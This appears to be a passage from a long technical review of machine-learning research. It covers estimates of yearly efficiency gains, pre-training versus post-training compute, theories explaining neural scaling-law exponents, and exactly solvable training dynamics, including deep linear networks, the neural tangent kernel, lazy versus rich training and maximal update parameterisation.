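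The arithmetic so far also leaves out better training data, which Gundlach's team did not test. Patel and Han tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Newer data gave a 12× gain, mostly through better filtering of web pages, and newer recipes gave a 3.7× gain.

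This is more consistent with Gundlach's results than it might seem. All seven recipes use Transformers, so the comparison excludes the most important change of architecture, the switch to Transformers itself. Gundlach's team also found only modest gains from later refinements. Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant, because much of it kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small experiments cannot measure. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because large ones have capacity to spare.

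### Why estimates of yearly progress differ so widely

Researchers often express such gains as the factor by which the computation needed to reach the same performance falls each year. Published rates differ widely. The four in the lower rows of this table are from Ho's survey for Epoch AI, with 95 per cent intervals where he gives them.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | Experiments with small models, 2019–2025 |
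| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Small experiments extrapolated to large budgets, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× (1.5× to 64×) | Statistics on published models |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× (2× to 40×) | Statistics on published models |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× (2× to 50×) | Statistics on published models |
| Scher, 2025 | 16× (median) | Fall in the computation needed for a given capability |

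The two lowest rates come from experiments, which can include only the improvements someone chose to test. Observational estimates include everything that changed between models, including secret methods and better data, but they rest on very few models because companies often don't disclose how much computation they used. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training computation. Taken at face value, that is an absurd gain of 5× a month, or 244 million times a year.

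The statistical models also need assumptions. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time, an assumption he now calls clearly false. Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could lower the estimated rate by as much as a factor of nine.

Studies also differ in what they count as training computation. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of BERT, an early Transformer, with 3 per cent of the computation, but only because BERT had already been trained. If a study leaves out the computation used to train the larger model, distillation looks like a very large improvement in efficiency.

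If efficiency gains grow with scale, there is no single rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, in which the amount of compute grows but nobody invents anything new. The models' efficiency improves by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always 2× that of ordinary Transformers of the same size, so by that comparison it doesn't improve.

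Ho's own best guess, counting all stages of training, is 10× a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. He adds that his guess might vary from day to day.

### GPT-5 and the later stages of training

Until 2025, every new GPT model had used more training computation than the one before. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), though this is an estimate because OpenAI has not published the figures. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, recounts that some people took this as a sign that scaling was over.

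It does show that a better method can beat a bigger final training run. Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, and the scaling law above describes its loss at this stage. Post-training then adjusts the model for use, and since late 2024 it has included "reasoning" methods that train the model to work through problems at length before answering. Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much computation as post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning methods gave the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. Part of that saving is offset because a model that reasons at length uses more computation for every answer.

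But it doesn't show that pre-training had stopped improving models. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow estimated the relation between pre-training computation and benchmark scores from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, and used it to predict GPT-4.5's scores from GPT-4's. GPT-4.5 had ten times as much pre-training computation as GPT-4, and did as well as the trend predicted or slightly better. OpenAI had found that post-training was cheaper to scale, not that pre-training had reached a limit. Post-training computation was growing tenfold every four months, by one estimate. Epoch AI expected that this pace could continue for only about a year, since post-training would by then take up much of the budget, and so it forecast that GPT-6 would probably need more computation than GPT-4.5.

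The final training run also uses only a small part of a laboratory's computation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development, including experiments, in 2024, and projects $9 billion for 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5 even though it took less to train. Media reports suggest that most of OpenAI's computation in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. This makes the effects of scale and method even harder to separate, because laboratories find better methods partly by running many experiments.

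OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research and large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. But Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size. Without the number of parameters, outsiders can't estimate its training compute as 6ND to check the forecast.

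## Why loss falls as a power law with size and data

The formula fitted to the losses of DeepMind's models has two exponents, about 0.35 for the number of parameters and 0.37 for the number of training tokens. An explanation of the scaling law should show why the loss follows a power law and why the exponents have roughly these values.

The puzzle is why the exponents are so low, since even a simple learner can produce a power law. Suppose a learner estimates a table of probabilities by counting how often each outcome occurs. As with opinion polls, each estimate is off by about 1/√D after D observations. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the excess loss falls as 1/D. This is a power law with an exponent of 1, and doubling the data halves the excess. With an exponent of 0.37, halving the excess takes about 6.5 times as much data.

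In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Yasaman Bahri and colleagues call the fast kind of scaling variance-limited and the slow kind resolution-limited. The two can occur together. In the regression models of *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024), loss falls slowly with whichever resource is the bottleneck, at a rate that depends on the details of the data and the model, and it falls with exponent 1 in the resource that is in ample supply.

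### The dimension of the data

One explanation of the slow power law is geometric. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are numbers encoding each example. Photographs of one face have millions of pixels, but if only the lighting and the angle change, they vary in a few ways. The network fits a function on this surface, and more parameters let it capture finer detail.

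Approximating a smooth curve with straight segments shows where the exponent comes from. Halving the length of each segment shrinks its gap from the curve to a quarter, and the squared gap to a sixteenth. On a line this takes twice as many segments, but on a surface of d dimensions it takes 2^d times as many patches. If the number of patches is proportional to the number of parameters, multiplying the parameters by 2^d cuts the loss to a sixteenth, so the exponent is 4/d.

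A low exponent therefore implies a high dimension. An exponent of 0.35 would mean that text has about 11 or 12 dimensions, while the 0.076 that Kaplan's team measured in 2020 would mean 53. Part of the difference arises because Kaplan's formula has no constant term for the loss that no model can remove.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the theory by training networks to imitate random "teacher" networks, which let them vary the dimension, measure it independently and confirm that the exponents matched the theory's predictions. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* reports that merging image categories into broader ones left the exponents unchanged, whereas changing the images altered them a lot, as expected if the exponents depend on the geometry of the inputs. Language is harder to fit into this theory because, as Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) point out in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*,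 a sequence of separate tokens has no obvious manifold.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) assume that what a model has to learn comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta. This assumption suits language better. A piece might be a fact, an algorithm or some other skill, and the model either has it or doesn't. They also assume that the model learns the most frequently used pieces first, and that the frequencies follow a power law.

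For example, suppose that each token requires exactly one skill. Half of all tokens require the most common skill, a sixth require the second, a twelfth require the third, and 1/(k(k + 1)) require the k-th. The skills after the n-th together cover 1/(n + 1) of tokens. A model with the 9 most common skills therefore fails on a tenth of tokens, and a model with the 99 most common fails on a hundredth. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, eleven times the parameters reduces the failure rate tenfold, so the exponent for size is close to 1.

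Adding data reduces loss more slowly than adding size, because the rarer a skill is, the more text it takes to supply enough examples of it. If learning a skill takes ten examples, the model needs 900 tokens of text to learn the ninth skill and 99,000 to learn the ninety-ninth. The same tenfold improvement therefore takes 110 times the data, which makes the exponent close to ½. In general, if the frequency of the kth skill falls as 1/k^(a+1), the exponent is a for size and a/(a + 1) for data.

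Michaud's team built an artificial task that meets these assumptions. It has 500 subtasks, and each is to determine whether the sum of three particular bits is odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then fell suddenly, but the average over all of them fell smoothly, as a power law. The theory is attractive because it explains how abilities could appear abruptly while the total loss falls smoothly. However, it predicted an exponent of 0.29 for the number of training steps, and the measured exponent was 0.45. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which Michaud co-wrote, acknowledges that the theory usually underestimates this exponent and suggests a variant for adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

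The evidence from language models is thin. Across six open Pythia models, Michaud's team measured a size exponent of 0.083, which implies that skill frequencies fall with an exponent of 1.083. To check this, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped them by the similarity of their gradients. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, but the team put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and on the artificial task the method gave 1.1 when the true value was 1.4. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Pythia losses with a constant term, which nearly doubled the size exponent. This raises the expected exponent for skill frequencies to about 1.16, which the grouping method is too imprecise to distinguish from 1.08.

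The theory also predicts a lower exponent for data than for size. Hoffmann's team originally published exponents of 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, which gave this some support, since the theory predicts 0.25 for data when the size exponent is 0.34. With the corrected constants, the theory predicts 0.26 for data, but the fitted exponent is 0.37, slightly higher than the one for size.

The loss on a typical token also falls gradually over several model sizes, unlike the loss on the artificial subtasks. To explain this, the theory has to assume that many skills each contribute a little to predicting that token. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

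The geometric theory and the skill theory may be special cases of one theory. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), Ari Brill models the data with percolation theory, the mathematics of how random links join points into clusters. Under some conditions, this produces subtasks whose frequencies follow a power law, a pattern Michaud's team had to assume. Under others, the loss depends on how finely the model can approximate the data, as in the geometric theory.

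### Interference between features

A language model must represent more than fifty thousand tokens, and many more abstract concepts, in vectors of at most a few thousand numbers. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue that the features overlap, which is called superposition, and that much of the loss comes from the resulting interference.

The amount of interference depends on the width m, the number of dimensions in each vector. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared overlaps between a vector of length 1 and m perpendicular directions add up to 1, so their average is 1/m. The average squared overlap between random directions is also 1/m, and when there are many more features than dimensions, even the best arrangement barely reduces it. If the loss is proportional to the squared interference, doubling the width halves the loss.

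Liu's team tested this on a small network with up to 10,240 features, adapted from the one Elhage, Hume and colleagues had used to study superposition. They controlled the amount of superposition by shrinking or enlarging the weights during training. With little superposition, the network stored only the most frequent features. Its loss depended on the total frequency of the rest, so it followed a power law only if the frequencies did, much as in Michaud's theory. With a lot of superposition, the loss fell approximately as 1/m, whether the frequencies followed a power law, an exponential or a straight line. The exponent rose clearly above 1 only when the frequencies were very unequal.

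They then measured a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 across four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. For Chinchilla's family, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 by multiplying the parameter exponent, 0.35, by 2.52, because the number of parameters in that family grows as the width to the power 2.52. Both width exponents are close to 1, though about two error bars below it.

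This evidence is weaker than it looks, because width and parameter count grow together in these models, so any theory that gave the right exponent for parameters would also give the right one for width. Liu's team also found that the squared overlaps in the models' output matrices fall roughly as 1/m, but those of random vectors would too. The theory covers only the storage of features, not the processing in the Transformer's layers. Liu's team supposes that the loss from limited depth falls at a similar rate, and expects depth to matter more in models above 70 billion parameters.

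### Deriving the exponent for data from the text

None of these theories derives an exponent from measurements of ordinary text. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) claim to be the first to do this, for the exponent b that relates loss to the amount of data. They propose that more training data lets a model use clues from further back in the text.

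They need two measurements. The first is how strongly tokens n places apart are correlated. For every pair of tokens, such as "Paris" and "France", they work out how often the second follows the first at that distance and subtract the rate expected by chance. This gives a table for each distance. The table's largest singular value, which is the strength of its strongest pattern, falls with distance roughly as 1/n^β.

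The other measurement is the next-token entropy Hₙ, the average surprise at the next token for an ideal predictor that sees only the previous n tokens. More context can only reduce Hₙ. As n grows, Hₙ approaches a limit H∞, and the gap Hₙ − H∞ shrinks roughly as 1/n^γ.

The derivation takes two steps. With D tokens of training text, the estimated pair frequencies contain noise of about 1/√D. A correlation at distance n is detectable only if 1/n^β is larger than the noise, so the longest usable context n* grows as

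n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

If the model makes nearly the best possible use of those n* tokens, its excess loss is the entropy that still remains at that length:

L − H∞ ∝ 1/(n*)^γ ∝ 1/D^(γ/(2β))

The exponent for data is therefore b = γ/(2β). Distant clues take more data to find when correlations decay fast (a high β), and they improve prediction more when entropy decays fast (a high γ).

Cagnetta's team tried this on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained Transformers from scratch on increasing amounts of each and compared the exponents:

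| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Decay of correlations, β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Decay of entropy, γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Usable context with ten times the data | 3.7 times longer | 3.4 times longer |
| Excess loss with ten times the data | 35% lower | 28% lower |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, five smallest training sets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
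| Measured, all the training sets fitted | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The agreement is good, although on TinyStories the measured exponent gradually decreases as the fit includes larger training sets. Cagnetta's team expects the formula to fail once the usable context approaches the model's maximum context length.

The theory also makes a more demanding prediction: how the loss on tokens with exactly n predecessors depends on D, for each n separately. These curves look quite different from one another, but when Cagnetta's team multiplied each loss by n^γ and divided each amount of data by n^(2β), they fell onto nearly the same curve, as predicted. LLaMA-style models on TinyStories were a partial exception, because their curves matched best with β at about 0.65, well outside the measured range.

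"No free parameters" is a fair description, but γ depends partly on models as well as on text. There are too many possible contexts to count, so Cagnetta's team estimated the entropy from the losses of well-trained models. That would be circular if the result depended on the kind of model, but they found similar curves for two families of Transformer, for Mamba (an architecture without attention) and for infini-gram, which looks up matching passages in the training text. A second weakness is that they fitted straight lines on logarithmic axes without subtracting H∞ from the losses. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving out such a constant can reduce an exponent by more than half. Here the omission affects both the prediction and the measurement, so the two can agree even if both are too low.

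The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context the data make available. Cagnetta's team found that this held in the Transformers they checked, for contexts of up to 12 tokens. They expect it to fail for shallow networks and for kernel methods, which predict from fixed similarities between examples. So even in this theory, the text alone determines the exponent only if the architecture can learn to use context this quickly.

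### Scaling laws without power laws in the data

Michaud's theory and Cagnetta's both derive a power law in the loss from power laws in the data. Barkeshli's team asked whether the data need to contain power laws at all. They generated text by walking around a random graph with 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 links, moving at each step to a randomly chosen neighbour. Each node is a token. All nodes have roughly the same number of neighbours, and correlations along the walk decay exponentially, so neither the token frequencies nor the correlations follow a power law.

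The loss of a two-layer Transformer trained on these walks still followed a power law, with average exponents of 1.03 for size and 0.75 for data. To check this, Barkeshli's team also fitted exponential curves, whose mean squared errors were about 7 times larger for size and 24 times larger for data.

This shows that power laws in the data are not necessary, but it doesn't refute the theories that use them. Only the current node matters for predicting the next step of a walk, so a longer context doesn't help and the mechanism that Cagnetta's team describe cannot operate. The Transformer has to learn a table of probabilities, which plain counting would learn with an exponent of 1, but the Transformer learned more slowly than that. Superposition could be involved, since Liu's theory needs no power law in the data, but Barkeshli's team leave this open.

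They also trained the same kind of two-layer network on text of increasing complexity. The simplest text resembling language came from a bigram model, which generates each token using only the one before it. Small Transformers trained on web pages produced the texts of intermediate complexity.

| Training text | Exponent for size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on the random graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
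| Text from a bigram model | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer Transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer Transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web pages | 0.50 | 0.41 |

With the architecture fixed, the exponent for size is half as large on real web pages as on the bigram text. The structure of language therefore seems to explain why the exponents are low, even if a power law can arise without it. The exact values are less reliable, because the exponents were 0.67 and 0.68 on a smaller graph with 1,000 nodes, and nearly all the fits changed with the range of sizes Barkeshli's team included.

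### Architecture, training methods and frontier models

Training methods may change the exponents too. When Barkeshli's team trained two-layer Transformers on web pages with the standard settings, the exponent for size was 0.35. It was 0.50 in the table above, where they adjusted the settings to the network's width by a rule called maximal update parameterisation. The context length and batch size also differed, so the rule may not explain the whole difference, but the results suggest that the exponent for size doesn't depend on the text alone. Barkeshli's team add that choosing the ideal optimiser and settings for every size might remove the power law in size altogether, since small models often fail to learn things that they have enough parameters to represent.

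*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, proposing that generic mechanisms fix the exponents and that changes to architecture or data affect only the coefficients. The paper presents this as a hypothesis worth exploring before it is fully verified. It is hard to reconcile with the table above, or with the different slopes that Gundlach's team found for Transformers and LSTMs. Cagnetta and colleagues raise a weaker possibility, that many deep architectures share the same exponent on a given dataset. This fits Gundlach's finding that modern and older Transformers have nearly the same slope, if LSTMs fall outside the group.

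No calculation like Cagnetta's exists yet for the size exponent. The geometric theory would need an independent measurement of the dimension of text, and the skill theory would need a reliable list of skills and their frequencies. Liu's theory gives an exponent for width, but converting it to an exponent for parameter count requires knowing how the loss depends on depth.

It is also unclear how far Cagnetta's result extends. The usable context in those experiments was only a few tens of tokens, and the value of γ for WikiText relies on three points. Frontier developers train on trillions of tokens, with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more, and mix web pages with code and other material. Barkeshli's team offer some reassurance about small experiments, because their two-layer Transformers with a context of only 100 tokens had exponents fairly close to Chinchilla's. But a developer's mixture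 may not behave like a single collection of stories or articles. Developers also choose what goes into the mixture, and Cagnetta's team cite work by Sorscher and others in which careful selection of training examples made the error fall faster than any power law.

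## Networks whose training can be solved exactly

Theories of scaling laws predict only a model's loss at the end of training. For a few simplified networks, researchers can calculate what the network computes at every moment of training. The two best-known simplifications make the network linear in different senses. A deep linear network has no nonlinear steps, so its output is linear in the input. A linearised network keeps its nonlinear steps, but its output is linear in the parameters.

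### Deep linear networks

A linear network with two weight matrices computes y = W₂W₁x. It can represent only what a single layer can, but it trains differently because the slope for each matrix depends on the other, as with a and b in the toy model that predicted abx. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved this training exactly in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* by splitting the task into parts that the network learns independently.

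Suppose a network receives the name of a living thing and has to predict its properties. A matrix records how strongly each name is associated with each property. A singular value decomposition breaks this matrix into modes, each linking a pattern of inputs to a pattern of outputs with strength s. The strongest mode might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

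For each mode, let a be how strongly the first matrix transmits the input pattern, and b how strongly the second matrix produces the output pattern. The product u = ab is how much of the mode the network has learned so far, and it has learned all of it when u = s. If the learning rate is small, a and b change smoothly:

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

Here τ is one divided by the learning rate. If a and b start out equal, these combine into one equation for the mode, which has an explicit solution:

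τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

u(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

where u₀ is the starting value of u. Learning is slow while u is close to zero, speeds up, and slows down again as u approaches s, so the curve is S-shaped. It reaches the halfway point at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1). With u₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 4 and a mode of strength 1 compare as follows:

| | Strength 4 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
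| Time to learn half the mode | 1.04τ | 3.45τ |
| Time to learn 99% of it | 1.61τ | 5.75τ |

The network learns half of the stronger mode 3.3 times sooner than half of the weaker one. By the time it has learned 99 per cent of the stronger mode, it has learned about 2 per cent of the weaker one. As the starting weights get smaller, the ratio of the times approaches 4, the ratio of the modes' strengths.

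This order comes from depth. With a single matrix, the equation is τ du/dt = s − u, and the network gets halfway through every mode at 0.69τ, however strong or weak the mode is. With L matrices that start out equally strong, it is

τ du/dt = L·u^(2 − 2/L)·(s − u)

For small starting weights, adding matrices makes the initial plateau longer and the rise after it more sudden. The theory also led to the advice to start with random orthogonal matrices, which rotate a vector without stretching it. Saxe's team trained linear networks of up to 100 layers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The number of training steps stayed about the same as they added layers when they started with these matrices, but grew when they used ordinary random weights.

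The solution assumes whitened inputs, whose entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Ordinary text violates this because some words are far more common than others. The solution also assumes that the starting weights are small and already aligned with the modes, so that the modes do not interfere with one another. In simulations, networks that started from small random weights without this alignment still followed the formula closely.

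Saxe's team also trained a nonlinear tanh network on 32 items with 1,000 properties each, and its learning curves had much the same shape. They cautioned that the similarity probably depends on the problem, and that their solutions should become inaccurate once a network leaves its nearly linear range.

Even so, the solution explains why the loss in ordinary networks can stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly, and why these networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones. It has also been useful outside machine learning. The review *Neural networks* (2023) describes later work in which deep linear networks learned broad categories before narrow ones, as infants do. Simple models of word embeddings learn in a similar order.

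### The neural tangent kernel

The other simplification relies on the fact that a smooth function looks straight from close up. If training moves the parameters only a little from their starting values θ₀, the network's output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient here is the gradient of the output, not of the loss. For each input, it is a fixed list of numbers, one per parameter, so the approximate model is a linear regression with these numbers as its features.

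Suppose the loss is half the squared error. One step of gradient descent on a training example xᵢ then changes the output for any other input x by

−η (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) K(x, xᵢ), where K(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀)

K is the neural tangent kernel. It measures similarity in a particular sense: how much correcting the network on xᵢ also moves its answer for x. If K stays fixed, the end of training has a closed form:

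f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − f₀)

In this formula, f₀(x) is the untrained network's output for x, and f₀ alone is the list of its outputs on the training examples. The vector k(x) contains the similarities between x and each training example, the matrix K contains the similarities between pairs of training examples, and y contains the correct answers. The formula is kernel regression with the untrained network's output as an offset.

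For example, suppose two training examples have answers 2 and 3, each has similarity 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other, and the network's output starts at zero. Solving the two linear equations gives weights of 0.67 and 2.67 for the two examples. If a new input has similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to them, the formula predicts 0.8 × 0.67 + 0.6 × 2.67 = 2.13. On the training examples, it gives exactly 2 and 3.

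Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that this description becomes exact for fully connected networks as their layers become infinitely wide, under the standard way of scaling the starting weights. In this limit the kernel depends only on the variance of the starting weights, the depth and the nonlinear function, not on which random weights the network started with. It also stays constant during training, because each of the many neurons has to change only slightly for the output to change a lot.

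The kernel also determines the order of learning. An eigendecomposition of K splits the error into independent patterns, and a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt), without the plateau of a deep linear network. Jacot's team calculated the largest eigenvalues for 512 handwritten digits. The first was 0.0457, for a pattern almost the same across all images. The second was 0.00108, so a very wide network would correct the first pattern about 42 times faster than the second.

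Real networks have finite width, so Jacot's team compared several widths. The kernel of a network 500 neurons wide grew noticeably over 200 steps of training, while at a width of 10,000 it hardly changed. The final predictions were less sensitive to width. On a problem with four training points, even networks 50 neurons wide made predictions close to the theoretical distribution.

For networks that stay near their linear approximation, the theory accurately predicts the error on test data and shows how the architecture influences what they learn easily. Simon and colleagues also cite recent evidence that language models stay close to this regime during fine-tuning, when developers adjust a trained model for a new use.

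But the features in the regression are the gradients at the random starting weights, and they never change. A network described by this theory therefore cannot develop a direction for "a French city is under discussion" that it did not start with. For the same reason, the theory often overestimates how much data an ordinary network needs. Some kernel methods avoid this limitation by adapting the kernel to the data, but the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network stays fixed.

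### Lazy and rich training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called this behaviour lazy training and showed that it comes from the scale of the network's output rather than the network's width.

A model with one parameter illustrates the effect. Let the prediction be α(w² − 1), with w starting at 1 and a target of 1. If α = 1, training has to move w to 1.41, which raises the slope of the output with respect to w by 41 per cent. If α = 100, training only has to move w to 1.005, and the slope rises by 0.5 per cent. Both models fit the target equally well, but the second stays almost linear in w throughout training. Multiplying a network's output by a large number has the same effect if the output starts near zero.

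Training that does change the internal representations is called rich. To compare the two, Chizat's team trained small networks to imitate a "teacher" network with three neurons. When the starting weights were small, the trained networks' neurons turned towards the directions of the teacher's three neurons. With large starting weights, the neurons barely moved, although the training loss still fell almost to zero. In a version with 100-dimensional inputs, the lazy networks did worse on test data.

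They then tried networks that people actually used for images. As they increased α for VGG-11, a convolutional network, from 1 to 10 million, its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs dropped sharply and then levelled off. Widening the networks helped the lazy ones only a little:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |
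| Wide VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Linear method on fixed random features | not given | 84.2% |
| Wide VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |

The gap of about 30 points exaggerates the benefit of learned features, because the lazy networks could not fit the training images. Some patterns in the error had such small eigenvalues that training hardly reduced them. Chizat and colleagues mention another team's linearised network, designed to avoid this problem, which reached 77.4 per cent. The linear method on random features came within 7 points of the best ordinary network. So a classifier with fixed features can do well on this task, but the ordinary networks still did better, and the theory of lazy training does not explain why.

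Very large networks don't have to be lazy. The standard starting weights shrink as one over the square root of the width, which leads to lazy training as the width goes to infinity. But several teams found that if the final layer's weights shrink as one over the width instead, the earlier layers have to move further, and an infinitely wide network still learns features. Chizat's team compared the two scalings in their imitation task. As they added neurons, test error got worse with the standard scaling but stayed low with the one-over-width scaling.

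### Maximal update parameterisation

Working out the right scaling for every layer gives a rule called maximal update parameterisation, or μP, which lets developers reuse a small model's settings in a large one. Without μP, the best learning rate usually changes with model size. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports one test in which the best rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten as an image classifier grew from 256 to 8,192 neurons per layer.

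The paper explains the cause with a linear network that has one input, n hidden neurons and one output, f(x) = V·U x. At the start, the entries of U are about 1 in size and those of V about 1/√n, which keeps the output moderate. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 adds θU to V and θV to U, where θ is a number that depends on the error. The new output contains the term θ U·U, which is about θn because U·U is a sum of n squares, each about 1. The same step therefore changes the output by about 256θ in a network with 256 hidden neurons and by about 8,192θ in one with 8,192.

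Dividing the learning rate by n fixes this, but the change in U then contributes only θ V·V/n, or about θ/n, to the output, so the first layer of a wide network hardly learns. μP instead gives the two layers different learning rates, 1/n for V and n for U, and starts the entries of V at about 1/n. Each layer then changes the output by about θ, whatever the width.

Those are the rules for plain gradient descent. Adam already adjusts for the size of the slopes, so its learning rates scale differently. If a developer makes a Transformer ten times wider, the rules for Adam are:

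| Weights | Starting variance, standard | Starting variance, μP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (such as embeddings) | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Hidden layers | ÷ 10 | ÷ 10 | Same | ÷ 10 |
| Output | ÷ 10 | ÷ 100 | Same | ÷ 10 |

μP also divides attention scores by d, rather than by √d as in the original Transformer. Dividing by √d suits uncorrelated queries and keys, but training makes them correlated, so their dot products grow in proportion to d.

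Settings carry over from small models to large ones because, under these rules, the effect of each training step approaches a limit as the width grows. The curve relating the loss to the learning rate also approaches a limit, as does its lowest point. In practice, the best learning rate settles at a modest width, while the loss keeps falling as the model gets wider. If everything about the network settled equally fast, a large model would be no better than a small one. *Tensor Programs V* does not explain why the best learning rate settles sooner than the loss.

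In the paper's tests, BERT-large, which has 350 million parameters, reached a test loss of 1.683 with settings tuned on a model of 13 million parameters, against 1.731 with the published settings. All the tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. When settings were copied across without μP, training diverged.

They also tuned the settings on a model of 40 million parameters and used them to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. Tuning took 7 per cent as much computation as the final training run, which reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings. The settings may not explain the whole difference, because the rerun also used a different kind of attention by mistake and had lower numerical precision.

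The theory behind μP also covers only width. Transfer across depth, batch size and length of training worked in most of the experiments, but the theory did not explain why. Researchers have since studied networks of infinite depth and found that each layer's contribution can be scaled by one over the depth or by one over the square root of the depth. According to Simon and colleagues, the two scalings lead Transformers to different solutions, and it is not yet clear which matters more.

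The tests show that the rule can work on a language model with billions of parameters. But they date from 2022 and come from the method's inventors, so they don't establish Imbue's claim that developers now use the rule at production scale.

Critics who say that experiments or a toy model could have led to the same rule are partly right. One can derive much of the rule from the linear network above in a few lines, so seeing why it works doesn't require the full theory of infinitely wide networks. But solving a toy model is also theory. Finding the rule by trial alone would have been harder, because the starting weights and the learning rates have to change together. Three kinds of weights with two settings each, and three candidate powers of the width for each setting, already give 729 combinations. *Tensor Programs V* describes earlier attempts to guess a large model's settings from a small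 one as hit-or-miss at best.

### Newer exact solutions

Until recently, lazy and rich training mostly had separate theories. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved two-layer linear networks for the whole range between them. What matters in their solution is the difference in scale between the two layers, which they call λ. For a single mode, λ is b² − a², which stays constant during training, and the equations for a and b combine into

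τ du/dt = √(λ² + 4u²) · (s − u)

When λ = 0, this is the S-shaped curve of Saxe's team. When λ is large, the square root is nearly constant, and u approaches s exponentially, as in lazy training. So a network with small weights overall can still be lazy if one layer's weights are much larger than the other's. The full solution also gives the internal representations and the tangent kernel at every moment. The solution still requires whitened inputs, a balanced start in which λ is the same for all modes, and a hidden layer exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and output.

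Other work includes the nonlinear steps that linear networks leave out. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that ReLU either passes a number on unchanged or outputs zero. Once you know which neurons are active for each input, you can treat the network as a set of linear networks that share weights, and apply the methods for linear networks.

One test used four points that a network could classify in two ways. Two of the coordinates follow the exclusive-or pattern, in which the answer is yes if exactly one of them is positive, so no straight boundary in those two coordinates can separate the answers. A third coordinate does separate them, by a gap of 2Δ. The calculation gives how fast a network would learn each solution, and the speeds are equal at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. A ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons closely followed whichever solution was faster.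 When Δ was smaller than this value, the network learned the more complicated boundary even though a straight one would have worked.

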